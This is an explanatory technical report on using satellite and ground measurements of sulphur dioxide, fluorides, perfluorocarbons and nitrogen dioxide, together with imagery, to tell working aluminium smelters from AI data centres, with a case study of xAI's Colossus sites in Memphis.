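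A smelter's SO2 emissions can also change when its output doesn't, because the sulphur content of its anodes varies. The European Commission recommends anodes with no more than 1.5% sulphur, and some European plants comply. Aarhaug and Ratvik expect good coke to become scarcer, which would raise the sulphur content of anodes. In 2016, the Mt. Holly smelter in South Carolina got permission to go from 2% to 3% sulphur, on condition that it made less metal.

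### From ultraviolet light to tonnes per year

A satellite can't weigh the gas leaving a stack. It records sunlight that has passed down through the air, bounced off the ground or scattered off air molecules, and come back up. SO2 absorbs some ultraviolet wavelengths more than others, so it leaves a pattern of small dips in the spectrum. In the simplest case, the depth of a dip gives the amount of gas along the light's path:

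ln(I<sub>0</sub> / I) = σ × SCD

I<sub>0</sub> is the light expected without SO2, I is the light measured, and σ is how strongly one molecule absorbs at that wavelength. SCD, the slant column density, is the number of SO2 molecules per unit area along the slanting light path. Analysts divide the SCD by an air mass factor to get the vertical column density. This factor accounts for the path and for how much of the light reached the gas. For SO2 near the ground it is around 0.4, because much of the ultraviolet light scatters back to space before reaching that height.

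Ozone is the main difficulty, since it absorbs far more of the same light. Theys, Fioletov and colleagues (2021), in *A sulfur dioxide Covariance-Based Retrieval Algorithm (COBRA)*, dealt with it by using the satellite's own readings over places without SO2. From those spectra they calculated an average, ȳ, and a matrix, S, that describes how clean spectra normally vary from one wavelength to the next. For each new spectrum y, the SO2 column is then:

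SCD = k<sup>T</sup>S<sup>−1</sup>(y − ȳ) / (k<sup>T</sup>S<sup>−1</sup>k)

Here k is the known absorption pattern of SO2. The formula measures how closely the difference from a clean spectrum resembles that pattern. It gives little weight to wavelengths at which clean spectra vary a lot. The method halved the noise of the standard product when applied to TROPOMI, the gas spectrometer on Sentinel-5P. Its monthly averages agreed well with ground instruments at Xianghe in China and Mohali in India.

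Even so, one pixel has a random error of 0.5 to 1 Dobson unit, the usual measure for such columns (1 Dobson unit is 2.69 × 10<sup>16</sup> molecules per square centimetre). A smelter's plume is much fainter than that, so analysts have to combine a year of clear days. They rotate each day's image so that the wind always blows in the same direction, which lines up the plumes, and fit a standard plume shape to the result. The fit gives the total mass of SO2 in the air near the source, α, and the emission rate follows:

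E = α / τ

τ is the average time before SO2 reacts or falls out of the air. Fioletov, McLinden and colleagues (2023), in *Version 2 of the global catalogue of large anthropogenic and volcanic SO2*, set it at six hours everywhere.

With that lifetime, a source of 8,000 tonnes a year has about 5.5 tonnes of SO2 in the air at any moment. Spread over 4,000 square kilometres, that is roughly 0.05 Dobson units, at most a tenth of the error in one pixel. Very dark or bright ground can create false SO2 readings of up to about 0.04 units, almost as large as the signal. Theys and colleagues found one such artefact along the Nile. Comparing the air upwind and downwind of a site removes most of this error, since the ground is usually similar on both sides.

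Fioletov and colleagues put the overall uncertainty of an emission estimate at about 50%. Most of it comes from the air mass factor, the gas's lifetime and the assumed plume width, which tend to be wrong by the same proportion every year at a given site. Year-to-year changes are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

### The SO2 catalogue and its smelters

Fioletov and colleagues applied this method to three satellite instruments and listed 759 sources worldwide for 2005–2021: 477 power plants, 106 volcanoes, 102 oil and gas sites and 74 smelters. They count a source as detected if its estimated annual emissions are at least three times the standard error. By that standard, the detection limit is 30,000–40,000 tonnes a year for OMI, an older instrument launched in 2004, and about 8,000 for TROPOMI. Theys and colleagues found that TROPOMI's limit ranged from 4,000 to 11,000 tonnes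 depending on the site.

The 74 smelters in the catalogue are poor evidence that satellites can find aluminium plants. Those discussed by name process copper, nickel or zinc, whose ores are often sulphides and release far more SO2 than aluminium smelting does. The copper smelter at Balqash in Kazakhstan emitted about 500,000 tonnes in 2005, about 40 times as much as the highest-emitting case in the table above. The category also includes a gold-ore roaster in Australia and bauxite processing in Jamaica, a stage of aluminium production that comes before smelting.

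OMI could not have detected the example smelter on its own. TROPOMI may or may not detect it, depending on its emissions and the site. An output of 12,600 tonnes is above the limit at any typical site, 8,400 is about equal to the average limit, and 6,300 is detectable only where conditions are good. Hawesville's smelter had a reported capacity of about 250,000 tonnes of metal, so it would have emitted roughly 4,000 to 6,000 tonnes of SO2 at full output. TROPOMI would probably have missed it while it was running, and so could not have shown that it closed in 2022.

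Satellite measurements of SO2 work best at low latitudes and over high ground and bright surfaces. Many smelters are in less favourable places because they were built in the north for its cheap hydropower. The catalogue excludes readings over snow and those taken when the sun is less than 20 degrees above the horizon. In Iceland, which has three smelters, the sun stays below that height even at noon from early October to early March. Icelandic volcanoes also release SO2, in some years within a few tens of kilometres of a smelter.

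Detection is much easier on the ground. Steinzor and Phillips report that a monitor near the Magnitude 7 Metals smelter in Missouri recorded SO2 above the federal limit of 75 parts per billion almost a quarter of the time in the first half of 2022. For 60 hours the level was four to six times the limit. None of the six US smelters then operating had a scrubber for SO2. Such a monitor can reveal a smelter too small for TROPOMI to detect, but installing one requires permission.

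Using satellite data, Theys and colleagues found three oil and gas sites in southern Oman that were in no emissions inventory. Estimated emissions from one of them, Tayseer, rose from 2,000 tonnes in 2019, too little to count as a detection, to about 20,000 tonnes in 2020. They identified the sites from ordinary satellite photographs. Identifying a suspected smelter would also depend mostly on photographs.

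### Coal, oil and other sources of the same gas

The power supply causes the worst confusion. Suppose a coal plant without scrubbers generates the example smelter's 760 MW. If it burns 0.4 tonnes of coal per megawatt-hour and the coal is 1% sulphur, it emits about 53,000 tonnes of SO2 a year, four to six times as much as the smelter at 2–3% sulphur. The 50% uncertainty on that figure is about 27,000 tonnes, more than double the smelter's own emissions, so stopping the potline while the coal plant kept running would change the total by less than its likely error.

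The coal plant would emit the same 53,000 tonnes if its electricity went to computers. If Rockdale's coal plant had stayed open to supply the Bitcoin miners, SO2 over the site would have looked much as it did when Alcoa was smelting aluminium there.

Oil can have the same effect. The catalogue includes a 202 MW floating power plant at Jieh in Lebanon that emits an estimated 20,000–30,000 tonnes of SO2 a year. A data centre drawing 200 MW from a similar plant would appear in SO2 data as a source about twice as large as a big smelter. Natural gas contains almost no sulphur, so turbines that burn it produce nitrogen dioxide but very little SO2.

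Satellite data can separate a smelter's sulphur dioxide from its power station's only if the two sites are far enough apart. Fioletov and colleagues can usually separate two sources 60–80 km apart, but they count sources within 20–30 km of each other as one. They would therefore count a smelter and its adjacent power station as a single source, and likewise a smelter near a cement works or a refinery.

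Coke calcining plants are another large source of SO2 in the aluminium industry. They bake moisture and volatile compounds out of coke before it goes into anodes, and they have kilns and coke piles but no potlines or rectifier yard. Steinzor and Phillips list ten stand-alone calciners in the United States. The largest, in Kremlin, Oklahoma, reported emitting 16,900 tons of SO2 in 2021, which is more than the example smelter would emit.

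### Fluorides

Fluorides are closer to a fingerprint of aluminium smelting, because they come from the bath itself. EPA (2020) names cryolite, aluminium fluoride and fluorspar as their sources. Hydrogen fluoride (HF) forms when the bath or its vapour meets moisture, most of which arrives in the alumina:

2 AlF<sub>3</sub> + 3 H<sub>2</sub>O → 6 HF + Al<sub>2</sub>O<sub>3</sub>

Measurements at working plants show HF rising quickly after each feed of alumina. It is less clear whether a hot pot still emits HF when the current is off. Aarhaug and Ratvik describe one set of laboratory experiments in which HF apparently stopped forming when the current was cut, and another in which it formed with no current. HF alone may therefore not distinguish a pot making metal from one that has only just stopped.

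In normal operation, a gas treatment centre captures more than 99% of the HF from the pots, according to Aarhaug and Ratvik. Based on their typical gas ratios and about 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of metal, the example smelter's pots would produce about 2,400 tonnes of HF a year, and its stacks would release about 34 tonnes. The resulting capture rate is slightly under 99%, but the ratios are rounded.

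More fluoride escapes through the roof, because crews have to open a pot's hood whenever they replace an anode, and a plant with 450 pots changes hundreds of anodes a day. Modern smelters typically lose a few tenths of a kilogram of fluoride per tonne of metal in total, or roughly 100–250 tonnes a year for the example smelter.

No satellite in routine use can map such a small amount of HF. 250 tonnes is about a thirtieth of TROPOMI's average limit for SO2, and HF is harder to measure than SO2. Satellites have recorded HF high in the stratosphere, where it forms as chlorofluorocarbons break down, by observing the sun through the edge of the atmosphere. That method doesn't work near the ground, where cloud and water vapour block the view. A spectrometer pointed straight down would have to separate the HF in the smelter's plume from water vapour and from the HF in the stratosphere above it.

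HF is easier to measure from the ground. Smelters already measure their HF emissions by shining an infrared laser along the roof vent at a wavelength that HF absorbs, and inspectors could do the same. Emissions of 150 tonnes a year might produce around 15 parts per billion of HF two kilometres downwind, assuming a plume 500 metres wide and 150 metres deep in a wind of 5 metres a second. A good open-path laser can measure that concentration if the wind blows towards it.

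Vegetation sampling doesn't require the wind to be blowing the right way at the time, because leaves absorb HF through their pores and keep much of the fluoride. A sample of grass or pine needles therefore reflects weeks or months of exposure. Samplers usually collect along several lines leading away from the site, since a fluoride level that falls steadily with distance suggests that the site is the source. Brickworks, phosphate fertiliser plants, coal burning and chip factories also release fluorides, but these sources seldom look like a smelter from above.

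Old contamination in the soil could make a closed smelter seem active. Steinzor and Phillips report that smelters produce about one ton of worn-out pot lining, rich in fluoride and cyanide, for every 40 tons of metal. Alcoa buried thousands of tons of it at the Badin smelter in North Carolina, which ran from 1916 to 2007. High fluoride in the soil there would show only that someone once made aluminium. This year's leaves are better evidence of current production, because most of the fluoride in them comes from the air.

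### Perfluorocarbons

When a pot runs short of dissolved alumina, the current begins to break up the fluoride salt instead, and fluorine combines with the carbon of the anode:

4 Na<sub>3</sub>AlF<sub>6</sub> + 3 C → 4 Al + 12 NaF + 3 CF<sub>4</sub>

A similar reaction makes smaller amounts of C2F6. A film of gas spreads under the anode and resists the current, so the voltage jumps from about 4 volts to more than 8, the usual threshold for an "anode effect". Smaller local shortages of alumina also produce PFCs, without any jump in voltage. These emissions are slower but last much longer, and at some smelters they make up as much as 90% of total PFC emissions. Plant records that count only anode effects can therefore greatly understate emissions.

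The International Aluminium Institute (2020) estimated that the world's smelters emitted PFCs equivalent to 0.55 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of aluminium in 2019. At that rate, the example smelter would emit about 35 tonnes of CF4 and 1.6 tonnes of C2F6 a year, assuming the warming factors of that period and a C2F6 to CF4 weight ratio of 0.046. Plants vary widely. In 2021, PFCs made up 55% of direct greenhouse gas emissions at Hawesville and 10% at Massena. Per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, Hawesville released about 11 times as much PFC as Massena.

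Scientists measure these gases by analysing air at fixed stations. The best-known network is AGAGE, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment. CF4 lasts about 50,000 years and C2F6 about 10,000, so almost everything that industry has ever emitted is still in the air. Against that background, a station records brief rises when the wind arrives from a region with smelters or chip factories. A weather model calculates where each sample of air has been, and researchers then look for the emissions that best explain all the readings together:

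c = c<sub>0</sub> + Σ (H<sub>i</sub> × E<sub>i</sub>) + error

c is the measured concentration and c<sub>0</sub> the background. E<sub>i</sub> is the emission from region i, and H<sub>i</sub> is how much each tonne emitted there raises the concentration at the station, according to the model. Since there are many more possible regions than stations, the readings alone can't settle the answer. Researchers start from an existing estimate of emissions and let the measurements correct it.

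*Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024) used data from nine stations in China and found that the country's CF4 emissions rose from 4,700 tonnes in 2012 (68% interval 4,200–5,000) to 8,300 tonnes in 2021 (7,700–8,900). It also found substantial emissions in the thinly populated west, where the aluminium industry has expanded, so smelters are the likely cause.

*Global distribution of tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and hexafluoroethane (C2F6) emissions* (Püschel et al., 2025) extended the analysis to the whole world and to 2023. It attributes 56% of CF4 emissions and 58% of C2F6 emissions in 2018–2023 to China. South and Southeast Asia's combined share of CF4 emissions rose from about 6% to 22%, but the uncertainties are large because the region has no stations of its own. The paper's global totals are 2.6 ± 0.3 times (CF4) and 3.1 ± 0.7 times (C2F6) those in EDGAR,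 a widely used emissions inventory.

Two referees doubted the regional detail in the estimates by Püschel and colleagues, who force their regional figures to add up to a well-measured global total. The first pointed out that this can improve the combined total for poorly monitored regions without showing how to divide it among them. The second was not convinced that the data could separate individual countries such as India, Canada and Russia. Both objections are sound, and if the measurements can't reliably separate India from its neighbours, they can't identify a single smelter.

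The Chinese figures lead to the same conclusion. The 2021 interval is 1,200 tonnes wide, as much CF4 as about 35 example smelters would emit. If the industry's emission factor is too low by the same proportion as EDGAR's totals, each smelter emits about 90 tonnes, and the interval still covers the emissions of 13 smelters.

Chip factories can also be confused with smelters because they use PFCs to etch silicon and clean equipment. Püschel and colleagues attribute 81% of global CF4 to aluminium but 48% of C2F6 to electronics. *Inverse Modeling of High Global Warming Potential Perfluorinated Greenhouse Gases* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tentatively links winter peaks in C2F6 in southeastern China to chip making. A high proportion of C2F6 therefore suggests a chip factory, especially alongside nitrogen trifluoride, which chip makers use and smelters don't. This confusion matters less to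 an analyst looking for data centres. Chip factories have rows of fans, as data centres do, but PFCs in the air beside a building with such fans would be a good reason to think it isn't a data centre.

Distance limits what the network can detect. If the example smelter's 35 tonnes of CF4 a year leak out steadily into a wind of 5 metres a second, the plume 10 km away might be 2 km wide and 500 metres deep, with about 60 parts per trillion more CF4 than the background of roughly 90. At 500 km, with a plume 100 km wide and 1.5 km deep, the increase would be 0.4 parts per trillion, close to the limit of the best instruments. A few flasks of air collected from a public road near the plant could therefore provide more information about one smelter than years of data from a distant station.

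### How much a detection or its absence is worth

Suppose a country has declared a site to be a working smelter, and a monitor suspects that the potlines are idle and the electricity runs computers. Let p be the chance that the instrument detects SO2 if the smelter is working, and f the chance that it reports SO2 when there is no smelting, because of noise or a neighbour's plume. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the site is a data centre than if it is not. Here it takes two forms:

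no SO2 detected: (1 − f) / (1 − p)

SO2 detected: f / p

With f at 2%, an assumed value for an isolated site, the results are:

| Chance of detecting the working smelter | Likelihood ratio if no SO2 is detected | Likelihood ratio if SO2 is detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (a wet scrubber, for example) | 1.03 | 0.4 |
| 50% (roughly the example smelter) | 2 | 0.04 |
| 95% (well above the detection limit) | 20 | 0.02 |

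In the middle row, a detection divides the odds of a data centre against a smelter by 25, while a non-detection only doubles them. In the top row, a non-detection barely changes the odds. If an unscrubbed coal plant is next to the site, f and p are both close to 100%, so a detection barely changes the odds either.

The analyst therefore has to estimate p before drawing conclusions from a missing signal. Scrubbers are the most common reason for a low p, and they are often visible in high-resolution images. Images don't show whether a smelter uses low-sulphur anodes, so the analyst would need purchasing records or a sample of coke. The analyst can check for snow, cloud and low sun in the satellite's own data.

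Inert anodes would remove two of the three signatures, sulphur dioxide and PFCs. They contain no carbon, so they release oxygen instead of carbon dioxide and PFCs, and they contain no coke, so they emit no sulphur. Steinzor and Phillips wrote in 2023 that the technology had not got beyond pilot projects. A smelter with inert anodes would still have a fluoride bath, so HF would become the main gas that could show the smelter was operating.

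Detecting these gases, like seeing full silos, shows that someone is smelting but not who is using the rest of the power. At Massena, where a cryptocurrency miner occupied part of the site, the remaining pots would have kept emitting all three gases. The annual SO2 estimates are too rough to reveal such a split. A detection limit of 8,000 tonnes implies a standard error of about 2,700, so the difference between two years has an error of about 3,800. SO2 at the high-sulphur example smelter would have to fall by 11,300 of its 12,600 tonnes, or 90%, to exceed three times that error. Stopping a fifth of the pots would free about 150 MW, enough for roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents, without a detectable change in the satellite record.

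Sampling CF4 close to the site is a much stronger test than TROPOMI of whether a conventional smelter is running at all, because a running smelter is so likely to be detected. Even if the example smelter's PFC emissions were as low as Massena's relative to its carbon dioxide emissions, air 10 km downwind would still contain nearly 20 parts per trillion more CF4 than the background. If several samples taken downwind on different days contained no extra CF4, that would be very hard to explain if the pots were working. The Hawesville smelter at full capacity was probably too small for TROPOMI to detect, but at its 2021 emissions ratio it would have released close to 60 tonnes of CF4 a year, enough to roughly double the concentration 10 km downwind.

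## xAI's Colossus in Memphis: a data centre in a former appliance factory

At Hawesville, TeraWulf bought a smelter for its power lines and is pulling down the buildings. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), instead moved into an empty appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and used gas turbines to make up for the site's small grid connection. The main building of this data centre, Colossus, still looks like a factory from above, so an analyst has to judge the site by the equipment xAI put around it.

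### The factory and its power supply

The appliance maker Electrolux came to the site in 2013 with $188 million in public subsidies and announced six years later that it would close the plant, according to TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*. Epoch AI's site profile, *Colossus 1*, reports that work for xAI began on 24 April 2024 with a new road. The Greater Memphis Chamber announced the project on 5 June but would not give the address, and its president cited "global security concerns" (NPR, 2024).

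By August the location was public. MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), a set of slides from the city's electricity, gas and water utility, labels the building on a map as the former Electrolux facility. The slides list 8 MW available immediately from an existing substation, 50 MW by 1 August, and 150 MW from a new substation in 2025. An MLGW fact sheet confirms that Electrolux had used the existing substation.

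xAI added computers at Colossus faster than the grid could supply power for them. Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at 139 MW on 2 September 2024, nearly three times the 50 MW the grid could then supply. It puts the figure at 278 MW in February 2025 and 340 MW in July 2025. *TVA approves Elon Musk's controversial data centre plan for more power* (Smart Energy International, 2024) reports that the regional power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), did not approve 150 MW until November 2024. An estimate of the load based on the substation in September 2024 would therefore have been at least 89 MW too low. The same method would give far too high a figure at Hawesville, which is still a construction site.

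### Thirty-five turbines

xAI began installing turbines soon after the June announcement, and local people noticed them first. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline from a legal group that represents xAI's opponents in court, describes what happened next. An air permit would normally reveal machines like these, but when the group asked the county health department for the site's permits in August 2024, the department had none. Officials said that an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. Fortune (2025) reported that the group's lawyers denied any such exemption existed.

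The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) counts 35 turbines in photographs taken from an aircraft. Their combined capacity is 422 MW, about the same as a TVA gas power station elsewhere in the state. The mayor of Memphis then said that only 15 were in use. A second flight on 24 April 2025 carried a thermal camera, which detected heat from 33 of the 35, according to TIME.

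The thermal images are good evidence against the mayor's claim, but they don't show how much electricity the turbines were producing. With 278 MW of IT power and an overhead of 1.2 to 1.4, the whole site would have needed 334–389 MW at full load. MLGW (2025) wrote in early May that the site could draw 150 MW from the grid. If that supply was already available on the day of the flight, the turbines would have had to provide the other 184–239 MW. Fifteen to twenty turbines could do that at full power, as could 33 at roughly half power. A turbine's exhaust is hundreds of degrees hot at either power level, and its casing stays warm for hours after it stops.

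xAI later removed the turbines that had no permit. On 2 July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent ones. The Tri-State Defender reported that these would have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

### What optical images established at Colossus and Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used Colossus and a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates to test what ordinary satellite photographs can show. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had worked on Epoch AI's site annotations, so the study is not an independent check on Epoch's method.

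For Colossus the author worked mainly from a high-resolution Airbus image of 19 October 2025. The author identified the building by the equipment nearby: three substations, rows of backup generators, gas turbines with round exhaust stacks, and two kinds of cooling machinery. The large white roof would not have been enough by itself. The author inferred that the third substation could supply about 150 MW because it was about the size of the second, which had a capacity of 150 MW according to the utility, MLGW. MLGW had independently announced another 150 MW for the site, so the inference was about right. But without the published capacity of the second substation, an analyst would have had only the size of a gravel yard to work from.

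The author also counted 12 turbines in the October image and concluded that xAI was keeping to its limit of 15. The count was within the limit, but a photograph can't show what the turbines emit. The study also wrongly says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. The company did not apply until January 2025, and the approval in July was for permanent turbines.

Ajman is a better test of company statements, because the building was new and free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2 showed its progress from May 2024 to November 2025. Khazna, the developer, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. It announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows a perimeter and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations.

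That image and Khazna's statement are eighteen days apart, so the image is not quite conclusive by itself, but the later images are. They show foundation work continuing in May and June, and metal framing still nearing completion on 22 August. The author allows that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". Khazna's schedule also slipped. It first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, then completion of an initial phase in December 2026.

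Tracking a project by its construction stages works much less well in a converted factory. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages to watch for: clearing the site, planning the halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, cooling and power equipment, and commissioning. At Colossus, the first six were over before xAI arrived. Images of foundations can also suggest how many rows of racks a hall will hold, but here the roof was already on. Data centres usually take 18–30 months from concept to commissioning, while Colossus went from a new road to 139 MW of IT power in 131 days. Sentinel-2 would have passed over about 26 times in that period, and cloud would have hidden the site on some of those passes.

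According to the author, photographs don't show the chips indoors, a substation next to a data hall may serve a neighbour, and equipment looks different from one company or country to the next. Recent high-resolution images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each. The author also considers optical imagery poorly suited to finding undeclared data centres from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic. This is the most important limit for anyone searching for such sites. The author expects the problem mainly with smaller sites in existing buildings, but Colossus, one of the largest AI sites in the world, is also in an existing building.

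### From fans to chips: Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI goes further than the Federation by estimating the number of chips from the cooling equipment. Once it has a lead from the news or a database, it looks for the exact address in permits. Searching for one site sometimes reveals others, as when its researchers looked for a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, and found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

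The next step is to identify the cooling equipment. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans on top (24 per chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene), while a cooling tower has a few much larger fans. The type matters because Epoch uses a separate formula for each to relate cooling capacity to the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. It derived these formulas from the specifications of hundreds of products.

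For the Google building in Omaha, the model's 210.5 MW works out at about 15 MW of cooling for each of the 14 fans. The permit gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but both describe how much heat the equipment is designed to remove, not measured heat from a working data centre.

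With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1, the Omaha building would have about 191 MW of IT power. Epoch's 80% margin, a factor of 1.4 either way, gives a range of 137–268 MW. Going by product specifications, the error could be as large as a factor of two. Where Epoch could compare its model with another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's result was 77% to 118% of that estimate.

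The last step turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking inside each server, and the IT overhead covers the remaining computing equipment. For servers other than Nvidia's, Epoch multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to cover both. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch infers it from the owner and the opening date, which adds a good deal of uncertainty. 191 MW would support about 230,000 H100-equivalents at Fairwater Atlanta's 830 watts each, or about 150,000 at New Carlisle's 1,270 watts. Combining both kinds of uncertainty widens the range to roughly 110,000–320,000.

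Musk had published the number of each type of chip at Colossus: 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. This gave Epoch better evidence than the cooling fans. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and a B200 as about 2.5, so the total is about 276,000. The rule of thumb of 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents would have given 340,000 for the site's 340 MW, about 23% too many.

xAI also changed the cooling at Colossus while keeping the same computers. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that xAI was removing air-cooled chillers and adding large cooling towers. By February 2026, xAI had disconnected or removed all the chillers. The Federation's October image was taken during this change, so an analyst who added up every unit in it could have counted both old and new cooling for the same computers. The Federation reports that Epoch's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW,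 compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

All these figures describe capacity, not whether the machines are running. Spinning fans are a sign of operation, but a satellite photograph is poor at showing whether they are turning, because the satellite passes over at about 7 kilometres a second and collects light from any one spot for only a few milliseconds. In three milliseconds, the tip of a 5.5-metre fan turning 150 times a minute moves about 13 centimetres, less than half a pixel in a 30-centimetre image. Two images taken a second or two apart might show the blades in different positions. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal imagery to find out when a site is operating, which works well but requires someone nearby with a drone.

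Epoch AI launched its Frontier Data Centers Hub on 4 November 2025 with 13 US sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The hub had 75 sites on 4 August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, and 96 by late November, with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. By 3 December 2026 its estimated share of the world's AI computing had roughly tripled, to 46%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and finds those under 100 MW harder to track down.

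### Nitrogen dioxide from the turbines

Air pollution does not reliably distinguish a smelter from a data centre, because turbines powering a data centre can pollute the air too. The heat of their flames makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx), including nitrogen dioxide (NO2), which satellites measure in much the same way as sulphur dioxide.

TIME commissioned the first satellite study of Colossus in 2025. Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee used data from TROPOMI and from TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over North America every daylight hour. They found that average NO2 was 3% higher after June 2024 than before. Peak levels rose by 79% immediately around the data centre and by 9% in Boxtown, a neighbourhood a few miles away.

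The 79% figure is weak evidence, although it made the bigger impression, because a peak depends on a few hours in which the weather or a passing plume from elsewhere can matter a great deal. Fu and Sun wrote that a nearby TVA gas plant had probably contributed, and they also mentioned traffic. Either could explain a change as small as 3% in the average.

The ground measurements were even weaker evidence. The city commissioned tests at three places on 13 and 16 June 2025, covering two 12-hour periods. MLK50 reported that the city's news release called the results "definitive and reassuring" but also described them as a snapshot. Chunrong Jia of the University of Memphis modelled the turbines' effect and found no threat to local air quality, but only if xAI's figures were accurate, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are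 true*.

A much larger group of turbines gave satellites an easier target. xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its turbines stand about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, count 69 of them by August 2026, only 14 with SCR. They averaged TEMPO data over two-week periods, lined up the plumes by wind direction and subtracted the pattern from before the turbines arrived. They then calculated:

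NOx emissions = 1.78 × 1.38 × u × L

L is the mass of extra NO2 per metre of the plume's length, and u is the wind speed. The factor of 1.38 accounts for nitrogen oxides other than NO2. The factor of 1.78 corrects for the method having underestimated NOx by that much at seven US power plants with monitors in their stacks. For the period after February 2026, the result was 870 ± 165 kilograms of NOx an hour, about 19 times the 47 kilograms expected from the 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi had approved for the site.

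Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, asked whether the increase was unusual. They took the NO2 column within 5 km of the turbines, subtracted the column 10–20 km away, and compared the difference with the same hours and days in 2024 and 2025. Between April and July 2026, the difference was 1.10 × 10<sup>15</sup> molecules per square centimetre higher than in those years (95% interval 0.58–1.66), or about half the earlier average near the site. In TROPOMI data for 656 US urban locations, Southaven had an anomaly score of 4.63, and no other location exceeded 1.82.

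The evidence that the turbines caused the rise in NO2 is strong. The extra NO2 lay downwind, fell by half within about 4 km and grew as xAI added turbines. Two nearby TVA gas plants would have had to emit 75 times as much as they did to explain it. Construction work at the site in 2025, before the turbines arrived, produced no detectable change. But ruling out the gas plants required hourly emission reports, which many countries do not publish.

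The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of four. Qiang and colleagues estimate 216 kilograms of NOx an hour from April to July, based on the turbines' specifications and hours of use. The satellite estimate for roughly the same months is 870, and would still be 489 without the 1.78 correction. In Qiang and colleagues' inventory, the turbines without SCR generated about 460 MW on average. To emit nearly all of the 870 kilograms, they would have needed to release about 1.9 kilograms per megawatt-hour, four times the inventory's average. Gas deliveries to the site, combined with emission tests on similar turbines elsewhere, imply 181–309 kilograms an hour from mid-July to September, so the lower estimate looks more likely. Gauld and colleagues calibrated their satellite method on isolated plants, and it may be less accurate at the edge of a city. Turbines can also emit more in service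 than in a test.

Either way, the turbines are a large new source. The disagreement matters more to an analyst estimating electricity from NO2, because a fourfold uncertainty in emissions makes the estimate in megawatts equally uncertain.

In the conditions of spring 2026, Qiang and colleagues could have detected emissions as low as about 100 kilograms an hour. At the average rate they give for turbines without SCR, 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour, a site would emit that much when generating about 220 MW. With SCR, the rate is about 0.04, so a site would have to generate 2,500 MW to emit as much. A data centre that runs on well-controlled turbines or grid power would normally be undetectable in NO2 data.

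Colossus 1 was a borderline case. According to TIME, its 35 turbines could emit 1,200–2,000 tons of NOx a year, or about 125–205 kilograms an hour. At half load they would emit around 60–100 kilograms an hour, which may be why the Tennessee study found so little change in the average.

The NO2 above a site therefore depends on how the site gets its electricity. Some smelters in the Gulf have their own gas-fired power stations, so an analyst would see NO2 there too. Detection can also come late. Neighbours in Southaven complained of turbine noise in November 2025, a month before Gauld and colleagues first detected a plume.

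### Colossus from imagery alone

Suppose an analyst had only a series of high-resolution images of Colossus 1, with no permits, press reports or statements from xAI.

| Date | What the images would show | Reasonable conclusion | What other sources add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Large building with a white roof and a small substation | Factory or warehouse | Electrolux has left |
| April 2025 | 35 turbines, rows of chillers, a second substation | Probably a large data centre that generates its own power | 200,000 Nvidia chips; no air permit |
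| October 2025 | Chillers and cooling towers, 12 turbines, a third substation | Data centre of a few hundred megawatts, perhaps expanding | The towers are replacing the chillers |
| June 2026 | Almost no change since February, apart from solar panels | Same operation as before | Anthropic has taken over all the computing capacity |

By April 2025 the analyst should have identified the site as an AI data centre. It had no long parallel halls, rectifier yard, alumina silos or gas treatment centres, which rules out a smelter. A chip factory would be harder to exclude, because it too has large chillers and a steady load. Cryptocurrency mining would be possible but unlikely, given such elaborate cooling. The images would give a rough figure for power and a much rougher one for computing capacity. They would not identify the owner, or show in 2026 that a different company had begun using the chips.

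That assumes the analyst was already looking at the right building. TIME describes a site that a casual observer could hardly tell apart from its neighbours, which include a power plant, a wastewater plant and a steel manufacturer. The new road of April 2024 would have attracted no attention. The first clear signs were the turbines and chillers, which appeared only when the computers were about to start work or already had. In practice, the chamber of commerce announced the project, the utility published a map and residents reported the turbines.

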